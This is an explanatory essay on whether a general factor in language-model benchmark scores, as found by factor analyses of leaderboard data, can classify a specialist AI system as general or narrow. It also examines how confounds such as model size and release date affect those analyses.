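# The general factor in AI benchmark scores, and whether it can classify a specialist system as general or narrow

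## What a general factor is and what it is asked to decide

Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When many language models take the same set of benchmarks, called a battery, the models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Human test scores have the same pattern, which psychologists summarise with a general factor, a single unobserved variable that accounts for most of the correlation among the tests in a battery. They call the human factor *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a comparable factor in the scores of 591 language models.

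A company might train a model mainly for code, protein structures, or chess. Such a model is a specialist in its training, but it may not be narrow in what it can do, since training on code, for example, might also improve other kinds of reasoning. Whether a factor that researchers computed from hundreds of other models can classify this one as general or narrow depends a good deal on what "general" means. The literature uses the word for three properties that are easy to confuse.

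### Correlation, level and breadth

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define artificial general intelligence as the variance that AI systems' performances share, which shows up as positive correlations between capabilities over a diverse range of tasks. Generality in this sense is a property of a group of systems. A single model has no such correlation, just as a single person has none. The group doesn't have to be highly capable. Gignac and Szodorai point out that *g* appears at every level of human ability, and that researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans.

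Most computer scientists and most of the public use "general intelligence" to mean a level of ability, usually the human level, as Ilić and Gignac observe. A level does describe a single system, but it can be high either because the system is good at everything or because it is superb at a few things, which raises its average despite weaker results elsewhere.

Whether a specialist system is general or narrow is a question about breadth. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate breadth from level by plotting the share of tasks that an agent solves, ψ(*h*), against the difficulty *h* of those tasks. The area under the curve, Ψ, is the agent's capability, and the curve's shape determines its generality. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it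 has a curve with a single step down, which gives maximum generality wherever the step falls. The spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), measures how far a curve is from that ideal, where M is the integral of *h*·ψ(*h*), and generality is 1/S. For a perfect step at difficulty *c*, Ψ equals *c* and M equals *c*²/2, so the spread is zero.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues open with an example showing that a list of task scores can mislead about breadth. Two agents each average 0.625 over six tasks. The first scores something on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks broader. The researchers then break the tasks into single items and sort them by difficulty and domain. The second agent now looks broader, because it solves the easy items consistently and does worse only on hard ones, while the first gets every item wrong in one of the four domains, including the easy ones.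 Any measure of breadth therefore requires first deciding which tasks are equally hard, and correlations across a population do not determine that.

These properties also occur separately in real data. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some people were very general by the step-curve measure. All the items were mazes, so the result shows generality only within that kind of task. The researchers also note that a population with a strong *g* may still contain a few very specialised agents.

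### From a table of scores to one factor

The analysis starts with a score matrix. In the notation of *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), it has one row for each of N models and one column for each of K benchmarks, and Xᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely their scores vary, so the analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, zᵢⱼ, is the number of standard deviations by which model *i*'s score is above or below the average on benchmark *j*.

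From this step on, every number is relative to the other models in the table. If all the models read English perfectly, their scores on an English reading test will not vary, so the test cannot contribute to the factor, however general a skill reading may be.

The correlation between benchmarks *j* and *k*, written rⱼₖ, is the average over all models of zᵢⱼ times zᵢₖ. It is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relation. A battery has a positive manifold when every pair of its tests correlates positively. Krakauer computes each correlation only from models that have scores on both benchmarks and requires at least five such models, a low minimum.

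The one-factor model is a stronger claim about the same table. For each model and benchmark it says

z = λη + ε, or with the indices written out, zᵢⱼ = λⱼηᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here ηᵢ is the position of model *i* on the unobserved factor, scaled so that its variance across models is 1. The loading λⱼ is how strongly benchmark *j* reflects the factor. The remainder εᵢⱼ combines skill specific to that benchmark with error. The model assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with η and with one another. It follows that the correlation between any two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, rⱼₖ = λⱼλₖ, and that each benchmark's variance, which is 1 after standardising, splits into λⱼ² from the factor and 1 − λⱼ² from the remainder. One factor can be too few even when there is a positive manifold, meaning that every correlation in the battery is positive. For example, two coding benchmarks may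 share something beyond the general factor.

Since nobody observes ηᵢ, the analyst estimates it from the model's scores, and the estimate is that model's factor score.

In the one-factor equation, each benchmark has a single loading that applies to every model, and each model has a single factor position that applies to every benchmark. If a model built for code does better on a coding test than its factor position predicts, the surplus can only appear in ε, the residual term.

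### Principal components and common factors

Many analyses of AI benchmarks report a principal component and call it a general factor. A principal component is a weighted sum of test scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the total variance as possible. Krakauer defines his "G-factor" as the first principal component of the standardised scores, and a model's "G-score" is the corresponding weighted sum. A common factor, by contrast, is a hypothetical variable behind the scores that is supposed to account only for what the tests have in common.

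Principal component analysis and factor analysis differ in what they put on the diagonal of the correlation matrix. A test's variance has a common part, which it shares with the other tests, a unique part and an error part (*Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes*, 2010). Principal component analysis leaves a 1 on the diagonal for each test, so its components can capture all three parts. Factor analysis replaces each 1 with an estimate of the common part, called the test's communality.

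A small example makes the effect visible. Take four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. Each benchmark brings one unit of variance, so the total is 4. The variance that a component captures is its eigenvalue, and for the first component it is

1 + 3(0.8) = 3.4,

or 85% of the total. The three other components get 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 each.

When the one-factor model is fitted to the same four benchmarks, λ² must equal 0.8, so each loading is about 0.89 and each communality is 0.8. With 0.8 on the diagonal in place of 1, the first eigenvalue falls to 0.8 + 3(0.8) = 3.2 and the others fall to zero. The factor therefore accounts for 80% of the total variance and 100% of the common variance. The same correlations can correctly yield 85%, 80% or 100%, so a reader who sees one of these figures in a paper needs to know which kind it is.

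In practice, the analyst does not know the communalities at the start. According to *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019), the usual first guess for each test is its squared multiple correlation, which measures how well the other tests jointly predict it. This guess is generally too low, as it is in the example, where it comes to 0.74. Extracting the factor and recomputing the communality gives 0.78, and repeating this gives 0.80, where the value settles.

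With K benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of total variance is r + (1 − r)/K. The second term comes from variance that the tests do not share, and it is largest in short batteries. Even four uncorrelated benchmarks give a first component with 25% of the variance. AI batteries are often short, so a share of 85% from four benchmarks and a share of 81% from twenty could come from the same underlying correlation of 0.8. The same *Overview* cites the finding that the two methods give similar patterns of loadings but different amounts of explained variance.

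The average share of variance a factor explains can also hide large differences between tests. A test's squared loading is the proportion of its variance that the factor explains. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) gives an example in which a factor explains 32.71% of the variance on average, but 95.65% for one variable and about 0.01% for another. Similarly, if a battery of language benchmarks included one protein task, the general factor might explain much of the variance in the language tests but almost none in the protein task.

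### The human pattern behind the idea

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the method in *General Intelligence*, a 1904 study of schoolchildren. At one preparatory school, he measured pupils' standing in four subjects, their musical talent, and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. All fifteen correlations between pairs of these six measures were positive.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
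|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Spearman was struck that the correlations shrink steadily to the right and downwards. One factor would produce this pattern, because each correlation would be the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. Any four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if one factor is responsible, multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same result each time. For classics, French, English and music, the products are 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42. Other sets of four fit a little less well, and the experiment covered only thirty-three children. Spearman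 concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Researchers still dispute whether such a function exists or the pattern has other causes.

Spearman allowed for individual exceptions. He remarked in a footnote that the best musician in the school was far from standing high intellectually, and that this did not contradict the result, because a correlation measures only a tendency. In another footnote, even more relevant to specialists, he discussed data from Columbia University students that fitted his scheme poorly. He thought this was because each student had concentrated on one group of studies. He wrote that to find the natural correlations, one had to go where pupils meet in every subject on roughly equal terms. The remark is weak evidence, because he was explaining away an awkward result,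 but it shows that he expected the pattern to hold less well in a population that had specialised.

Later work confirmed the positive manifold on a far larger scale. Ilić and Gignac collect figures showing that correlations between human cognitive tests average about 0.45 to 0.50, and that the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in performance. The two ranges are consistent, because under a single factor with equal loadings, the factor's share of total variance equals the average correlation. The range is wider for single tests. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, attributes 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any one test to the general factor.

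That leaves a great deal for other factors to explain, and psychologists arrange all the factors in a hierarchy with the general factor at the top. Kyllonen summarises the levels below it as about eight to ten broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge, and then about eighty narrow ones, such as induction. The general factor can be linked to test scores in two ways. In a higher-order model, it influences the broad abilities, which in turn influence test scores. In a bifactor model, each test directly reflects both the general factor and one narrower factor independent of it. Gignac and Szodorai consider the evidence too limited to choose between the two models. The choice matters for a specialist system because a bifactor model allows it to be very high on a coding factor and anywhere on the general one.

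Throughout this work, *g* describes differences among people. Nobody designed it to sort minds into general and narrow ones. Spearman proposed using it to find out how accurately each school examination measures general intelligence, and then how much weight general intelligence should have beside the other qualities a post requires, which is a way of ranking candidates. School psychologists also try to read a pupil's strengths and weaknesses from a profile, the pattern of scores across tests rather than their overall level. Critics whom Kyllonen reviews think such profiles are often unjustified, because the general factor is so dominant and the broad abilities overlap so heavily. The pupils all have a broad range of abilities, so psychologists never needed *g* to classify anything like a chess engine, which plays better than any human but cannot read a sentence.

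## Factor analyses of large sets of language models

Researchers looking for a general factor in language models need scores from many models on the same tests. Public leaderboards provide these scores by running each submitted model through a fixed set of tests and ranking the results. One leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, has collected scores for thousands of models. Studies of such data consistently find that the scores correlate strongly, but the number of factors they report ranges from one to eight.

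### The early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the scores better than one. A sample of 29 models is very small for factor analysis. The 27 tasks produce 351 pairwise correlations, and with 29 models an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.73.

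A year later, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, with scores for 3,862 models downloaded from Hugging Face in March 2024. Many of the models were slight variations on one another. Factor analysis treats each model as a separate case, so a hundred lightly altered versions of one strong model would count as a hundred confirmations that high scores go together. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to remove the most redundant entries and also dropped models that had since disappeared from the site, which left 2,415. They then treated two models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and names within twenty single-character edits of each other. Removing these duplicates left 591 models.

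Names are a crude guide to ancestry, since two models built on the same base can have completely different names. The results were very similar in the samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so the cut-off doesn't seem to matter much. But all three samples probably contain families of related models, so their agreement is less reassuring about the effect of shared ancestry.

The twelve tests were meant to cover four of the broad abilities in the human hierarchy, with three tests each for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Nine came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from abstract algebra to marketing. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. The three knowledge composites correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with one another, so in this sample they are effectively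 one test. The researchers had dropped items that did not correlate positively with the rest of the same test, which makes each test more reliable and probably raised the correlations a little.

The predicted structure, four broad abilities with a general factor above them, failed because the fitted model gave some factors negative residual variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis, a standard procedure for choosing the number of factors, then suggested a single factor, but the one-factor model fitted badly. Its Tucker–Lewis index, which measures how far a model improves on the assumption that the tests are unrelated, was 0.814, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A two-factor model raised the index only to 0.870.

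Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with a general factor behind all twelve tests, a narrower factor behind the knowledge and reading tests, and extra correlations between three pairs of tests. Its fit was 0.977, partly because they chose the extra correlations after seeing which pairs of tests the simpler models failed to explain. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, and every test loads on it at 0.64 or more. The highest loading is 0.96, for a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions.

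They also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This coefficient is the share of variance in the *total* score that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score.

The general factor's share of the variance in total scores is higher than 65.6% because adding up tests accumulates what they share, while much of what is specific to each test averages out. The published averages give a somewhat lower value if all twelve standardised scores count equally. With a mean loading of 0.81, the general factor contributes (12 × 0.81)² ≈ 94.5 to the variance of the total. With a mean correlation of 0.73, that variance is 12 + (132 × 0.73) ≈ 108.4, so the general factor's share is 0.87. This is close to the mid-to-high 0.80s that researchers usually find for human test batteries. On either figure, differences between models in total score mostly reflect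 the general factor.

The average correlation between tests is clearly above the human average of 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac suggest that measurement explains part of the difference. Random error weakens correlations, and their tests had a median reliability of 0.97, partly because their median length was 300 items, too many for a person to answer without tiring. The mean correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests, and similar tests tend to correlate more strongly. In people, the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, the best-known human intelligence tests, correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60. Neither explanation accounts for the whole difference.

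### Ability, achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence for two reasons. First, their analysis included no spatial tests, and they expect true general intelligence to appear in both verbal and spatial tasks. Second, under the definition Gignac had proposed with Szodorai, a system shows intelligence by completing tasks that are new to it, but a language model's training data may have included very similar tasks. High scores might then reflect achievement, or learned expertise.

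Ilić and Gignac illustrate the problem with Watson, the IBM system that beat two *Jeopardy!* quiz show champions in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that Watson had not shown intelligence, because its makers had built it to answer that kind of question. He proposed a harder challenge, in which a system would take an unfamiliar battery of IQ tests written by experts, with no data or algorithms supplied after the fact. Ilić and Gignac think language models have met this challenge to some extent, since developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But they also cite evidence that the models generalise poorly and make errors that people of modest ability would avoid, and they leave the question open.

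Correlations between benchmark scores cannot show whether the general factor reflects an ability to solve unfamiliar problems or only broad knowledge. If some developers train on more and better text, their models will know more history, law and algebra, and a strong general factor will appear even if no model ever solves an unfamiliar problem. The distinction is important for a specialist system. Training on code may give a model a great deal of expertise in code, but a high score on coding benchmarks does not show whether the training improved anything else.

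### Newer batteries

The general factor also appears with more recent models and harder benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis, to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

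Among the models analyzed, those that score higher on one of the ten benchmarks tend to score higher on the others. Haznitrama and colleagues infer that many current benchmarks measure the same underlying construct. The analysis does not establish this, because scores for two different skills can also rise together when developers improve both at once.

Results may depend heavily on which tests are included. One study adapted three tests from neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. But the picture version of one test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver completes a grid of patterns, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are far too few to be sure, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.09 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. Still, such picture puzzles are among the best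 measures of fluid reasoning in people, and text benchmarks may hardly measure whatever abilities they require of a language model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has calculated correlations between pairs of benchmarks without fitting a factor model, and found a median of 0.73. This is a *rank* correlation, which measures only how similarly two benchmarks order the models, so it isn't directly comparable with the mean of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. An advantage of rank correlation is that it can still be high when the best models all bunch near 100% on one benchmark but spread out on the other.

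*IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more divided structure, with eight factors extracted from the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,287 leaderboard entries but only six benchmarks. It analyses the models' answers to individual questions and directly compares several possible structures.

| Study | Systems | Tests | What the researchers analysed | Result |
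|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Task scores | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, nine from MMLU | Test scores | General factor (66% of variance) and one narrower factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Benchmark scores | One factor (75% of variance) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 benchmarks | Benchmark scores | Eight factors |
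| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | 6 benchmarks, about 20,700 items | Answers to single items | General factor and six benchmark factors |

### Why the number of factors varies

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. The simplest rule, Kaiser's, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component with an eigenvalue below 1 captures less variance than a single standardised test contributes.

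Kaiser's rule counts too many factors when there are many tests and few systems. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, the size of the one Maimon and colleagues used, the true correlations are all zero and every true eigenvalue is 1. But with only 60 rows, some columns will correlate by chance, which spreads out the observed eigenvalues. The standard approximation for random tables puts the largest at about 3.2 and around eighteen of the 44 above 1, so Kaiser's rule would count around eighteen factors where there are none.

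Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst generates many random tables the same size as the real one, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the random tables. The threshold is therefore higher for smaller samples.

A dominant general factor complicates both rules because the eigenvalues must add up to the number of tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a mean correlation of 0.73 gives a first eigenvalue of at least 1 + 11(0.73) ≈ 9.0, which leaves at most 3.0 for the other eleven components. Random tables with 591 rows and 12 columns have a second eigenvalue of roughly 1.2, so a second factor would need about 40% of the remainder to count. A real but modest coding or reading factor could easily fall short of that. This probably explains how parallel analysis could recommend one factor when the one-factor model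 fitted so poorly. Haznitrama and colleagues' single-factor result needs the same caution, since the general factor there leaves at most 2.5 of ten units. When parallel analysis finds one factor, only one stood out from chance by this test, and smaller ones may exist. Ilić and Gignac also cite a simulation study in which the procedure picked the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

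When there are many benchmarks and few models, an analysis can also find too many factors. Suppose that one factor accounts for all the correlations among 44 benchmarks, and that the average correlation is 0.45, as it is among tests given to people. With 60 models, chance alone would give about eight further components an eigenvalue above 1. So whether eight factors found in a table of this size represent eight abilities depends heavily on how the analyst separated factors from noise.

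Apart from noise, the breadth of the battery affects how many factors an analysis finds. A narrow factor can appear only if at least two or three tests reflect it. If a battery has only one coding benchmark, any special coding skill ends up in that benchmark's residual, where it is indistinguishable from error, but with five the skill becomes visible as a factor. A battery of 44 benchmarks can therefore reveal distinctions that a battery of ten cannot, and may legitimately yield more factors from the same models.

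The range of models has a similarly large effect. The sample of Ilić and Gignac ran from models with about 100 million parameters to a few with more than 80 billion. When weak and strong models are pooled, differences in overall strength swamp everything else. Take two tests that correlate at 0.73 because each has 73% of its variance from a common factor and 27% from elsewhere. Now keep only models that are closer together in overall strength, so that the standard deviation of the factor is half as large. Its variance falls to a quarter, and the correlation becomes

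(0.73 × 0.25) / (0.73 × 0.25 + 0.27) ≈ 0.40.

The general factor is now much weaker and smaller factors can now appear, even though the tests and the models are the same. Samples also differ in how much their models vary in release date and size, and wider variation can inflate the general factor in the same way.

Three factors are compatible with a general factor, because if the three correlate, a general factor can sit above them, as it does in the hierarchy of human cognitive abilities. Ilić and Gignac took the 0.78 correlation between the factors in their unsuccessful two-factor solution as a sign of a substantial general factor.

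### The bifactor model and its rivals

Hardy and colleagues proposed six possible factor structures and tested how well each explained the data, instead of counting factors. They used a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, with submissions up to March 2025. Its six benchmarks cover professional and academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), a mix of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH), reasoning over long narratives (MuSR) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The models had given nearly 88 million answers, each marked right or wrong.

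Six structures is a lot to keep in mind, but they differ only in how they connect the general factor to the benchmarks:

- Independent factors: each benchmark has its own factor, and these are uncorrelated.
- One general factor: nothing else is shared.
- Hierarchical: each benchmark has a factor, and a general factor influences the benchmark factors.
- Correlated factors: each benchmark has a factor, and these may correlate freely.
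- Bifactor: every item reflects the general factor directly, and also an independent factor for its benchmark.
- Correlated bifactor: the same, except that the benchmark factors may correlate with one another.

Because an answer is either right or wrong, the model assumes an unobserved score behind it, and the answer is right when this score passes a threshold. For model *i* and item *j* in benchmark *k*, the bifactor equation is

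y*ᵢⱼ = aⱼgᵢ + bⱼsᵢₖ + εᵢⱼ.

Here gᵢ and sᵢₖ are the model's positions on the general factor and on the factor specific to benchmark *k*, aⱼ and bⱼ are the item's loadings on them, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder, as in the one-factor equation. The factors g and s are uncorrelated by assumption. With all the variances scaled to 1, two items from different benchmarks correlate at aⱼaₗ, and two items from the same benchmark correlate at aⱼaₗ + bⱼbₗ. If every a is 0.6 and every b is 0.4, items correlate at 0.36 across benchmarks and 0.52 within them, and a one-factor model cannot reproduce both numbers.

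The hierarchical model is more rigid than the bifactor model. Its general factor affects an item only through the benchmark factor, so the ratio of general to specific influence must be the same for every item in a benchmark. The bifactor model lets this ratio vary, so one mathematics problem might depend mostly on general reasoning and another mostly on knowing a particular technique.

Fitting any of these structures to more than 20,000 items at once is impractical, so Hardy and colleagues drew small random sets of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to each set, and repeated this 400 times. They used the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) to measure how well each structure reproduces the correlations. Higher CFI and lower RMSEA are better. They also tested each structure's predictions on held-back answers using the area under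 the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the medians.

| Structure | CFI | RMSEA | AUC on held-back answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
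| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model because it does well at both reproducing the correlations and predicting held-back answers, and is still simple enough to interpret. The correlated bifactor model reproduces the correlations best, but its predictions for held-back answers are barely better than guessing, a typical sign of overfitting. They keep it as an upper limit on how well a model could fit. They also concede that it would probably perform best with more items per sample, and that this would not mean its structure is closer to the truth.

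The evidence for a general factor comes almost entirely from the correlations between benchmarks. Predictions of held-back answers add little, since six independent factors predict them almost as well as the bifactor model does (0.90 against 0.91), presumably because a language model's other answers on the same benchmark are a good guide. But independent factors can't explain why the benchmarks correlate, so they fit the correlations poorly (CFI of 0.31).

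The bifactor model also fits imperfectly, though better than the alternatives. Its CFI is 0.80, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Hardy and colleagues point out that such cut-offs come from studies with fewer cases and items, where small imperfections matter less. This is a fair defence of the comparison between structures, but a weaker defence of the claim that any of them describes how the language models' abilities are organised.

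### Good fit with meaningless labels

A bifactor model has many more loadings to adjust than a one-factor model, so it will fit better even if its groups of items are meaningless. To measure this effect, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the items among the benchmarks, so that an algebra problem might carry the label of the instruction-following benchmark, while keeping the number of items under each label the same. They then refitted the structures and summarised the results over all the item samples.

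The one-factor model has an estimated CFI of 0.760 in this summary. The bifactor model has a CFI of 0.843 with the correct labels and 0.797 with shuffled ones, so about 45% of its advantage over the one-factor model remains when the labels are random. The correlated bifactor model keeps about 87% of its advantage, with its CFI falling only from 0.886 to 0.869. Even with shuffled labels, it fits better than the ordinary bifactor model with the correct ones. RMSEA, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, supports the bifactor model more strongly. On that measure, nearly all of the bifactor model's advantage disappears after shuffling, as it should if the advantage came from the real benchmarks.

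An analyst can group items under a label such as "coding" or "mathematics", fit a bifactor model, and get a good fit and a set of factor scores, even though part of the improvement in fit would have appeared for any arbitrary group of items. Good fit alone therefore does not establish that the items share a skill. The useful measure is how much better the model fits with the real grouping than with a random one.

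The labels also miss connections between particular items. Even in the best structures, some pairs of items remained correlated after accounting for the factors, and Hardy and colleagues found that every structure underestimated the relationships between items from different benchmarks. A shared artefact could cause this. For instance, if some models often give answers in the wrong format, they will fail all the items with strict format requirements, whatever the subject.

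The narrower factors are often measured unreliably once the general factor is accounted for. In held-out data, the general factor in the bifactor model had a median reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the factor specific to instruction following, 0.62 for mathematics, and only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four. Small item samples partly explain the low values, but in samples of this size, most of the apparent difference between two models on the science-specific factor, for example, would be noise. A mathematics specialist is therefore easier to detect with this battery than a biology specialist.

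Under the bifactor model, two language models can have identical totals on every benchmark but differ on g and the specific factors, because they got different items right. One might solve items that depend on general ability, while the other solves items that depend on skills specific to each benchmark. In principle, item-level data can distinguish such models when their six benchmark totals can't.

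As in the earlier studies, many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions, merges or compressed copies of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,287 independent cases. Hardy and colleagues control for who submitted a model in their later regressions, but not when they compare the six structures.

### The sample and the single model

All these analyses describe how benchmark scores correlate across the models in a sample. If a new model comes from the same population, a good score on one benchmark is a reasonable basis for expecting good scores on the others. The analyses cannot show what causes the correlations. A shared ability would produce them, but so would developers increasing data quality, computing power and model size together, because each can raise many scores at once.

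The correlations also reveal little about any one model. Suppose we added a mathematics specialist to the 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's study, and it scored 3 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 1.5 below average in reading. If those two tests had previously correlated at 0.73, the specialist would contribute a product of 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5, but the correlation averages such products over 592 models, so it would fall only to about 0.72. The positive manifold and the general factor would be practically the same, even though the set now included a model with very uneven abilities.

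## Checks on release date, model size and choice of models

Language models improve quickly, so a table of scores that covers several years mixes weak earlier models with strong later ones. Any two benchmarks will then correlate, because the later models beat the earlier ones on both. Mixing small and large models has the same effect. Part of the general factor may therefore exist only because developers improved performance on all the benchmarks at once.

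A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Take an early cohort and a late cohort of equal size, and give both a code test and a history test. Within each cohort the tests are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, but the late cohort's mean is 4 points higher on both. In the pooled table, each cohort's mean lies 2 points from the overall mean. This adds 2² = 4 to the variance of each test and 4 to the covariance between them, so the correlation is

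4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8.

If five tests followed this pattern, the first component would account for 84% of the variance, even though no two tests correlate among models of the same age. The correlation disappears if the analyst subtracts each cohort's mean from its members' scores. Researchers make a similar adjustment to real data by using regression to predict each benchmark score from a model's size or release date. They then analyse the residuals, the part of each score that the prediction misses.

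### Adjusting for model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size in the scores of 4,395 models on the later Hugging Face leaderboard, using 19 subtasks of the reasoning benchmark BBH. For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters. The curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the subtask. After he removed this effect of size, the mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19, or from 62% to 49% of the variance.

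Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remains, and size alone could not have produced it. If two subtasks were related only through size, their correlation could not exceed the square root of the product of the shares of variance that size explains in each. Even for the subtasks that size predicts best, this limit is about 0.52, which is below the average correlation that Kearns observed.

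Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is an illusory proxy for scale. In his standard five-factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. When he added model size and applied a logit transformation, which stretches out scores near the guessing rate and near 100%, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But with the transformation alone, they accounted for 41% and 37%, so the change came almost entirely from the transformation. The five factors can also correlate with one another, so they could still share a general factor.

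The logarithm of model size accounted for about half of the variation between models on the dominant factor (R² = 0.47). Some of the rest may still be due to scale, because performance also depends on how much text and computing power went into training, which parameter count doesn't measure.

### Adjusting for release date

Developers of the strongest models mostly keep parameter counts secret. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used release date instead of parameter count, with scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data cover 421 configurations, each a base model at one reasoning or effort setting. Only 96 have scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work such as professional writing or banking procedures. The first component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance in those 96, and release date explains about half of the variance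 in scores on the leading factor (R² = 0.505).

The two-cohort pattern also appears in these data. Zhu clustered 409 configurations by their scores on nine benchmarks and found an older group of 302, with a median release date of September 2025, and a newer group of 107, with a median of March 2026. The older group averaged 13.7 on the leaderboard's overall index, and the newer group averaged 37.1.

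Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice the estimate. When Zhu kept only one row per base model, the table lost just seven rows, but the share before adjustment rose to 90.2% and the drop grew to 24.1 points.

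Zhu's method of measuring the share probably explains some of this instability. In a one-factor model the first factor has 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors, although parallel analysis supported only one. The second factor has 2.34 units of variance, but no component after the first has more than 0.91. The second factor must therefore contain part of the general dimension, so 74.5% understates how dominant that dimension is. The direction of the change is plausible, but its exact size deserves little weight.

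Krakauer gives a clearer comparison of results before and after removing the time trend, but on a much smaller sample. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond (graduate science), MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, it explained 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, with a mean of 0.71.

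The 77% is a share of the variance left after adjusting for release date, so the drop from 90% to 77% understates how much of the general component is associated with date. In Krakauer's data, release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If it explained 60% in every benchmark, the adjustment would leave 40% of the original variance. The first component would have 77% of that 40%, or about 31% of the original variance, compared with 90% before the adjustment. Release date would then account for nearly two-thirds of the general component.

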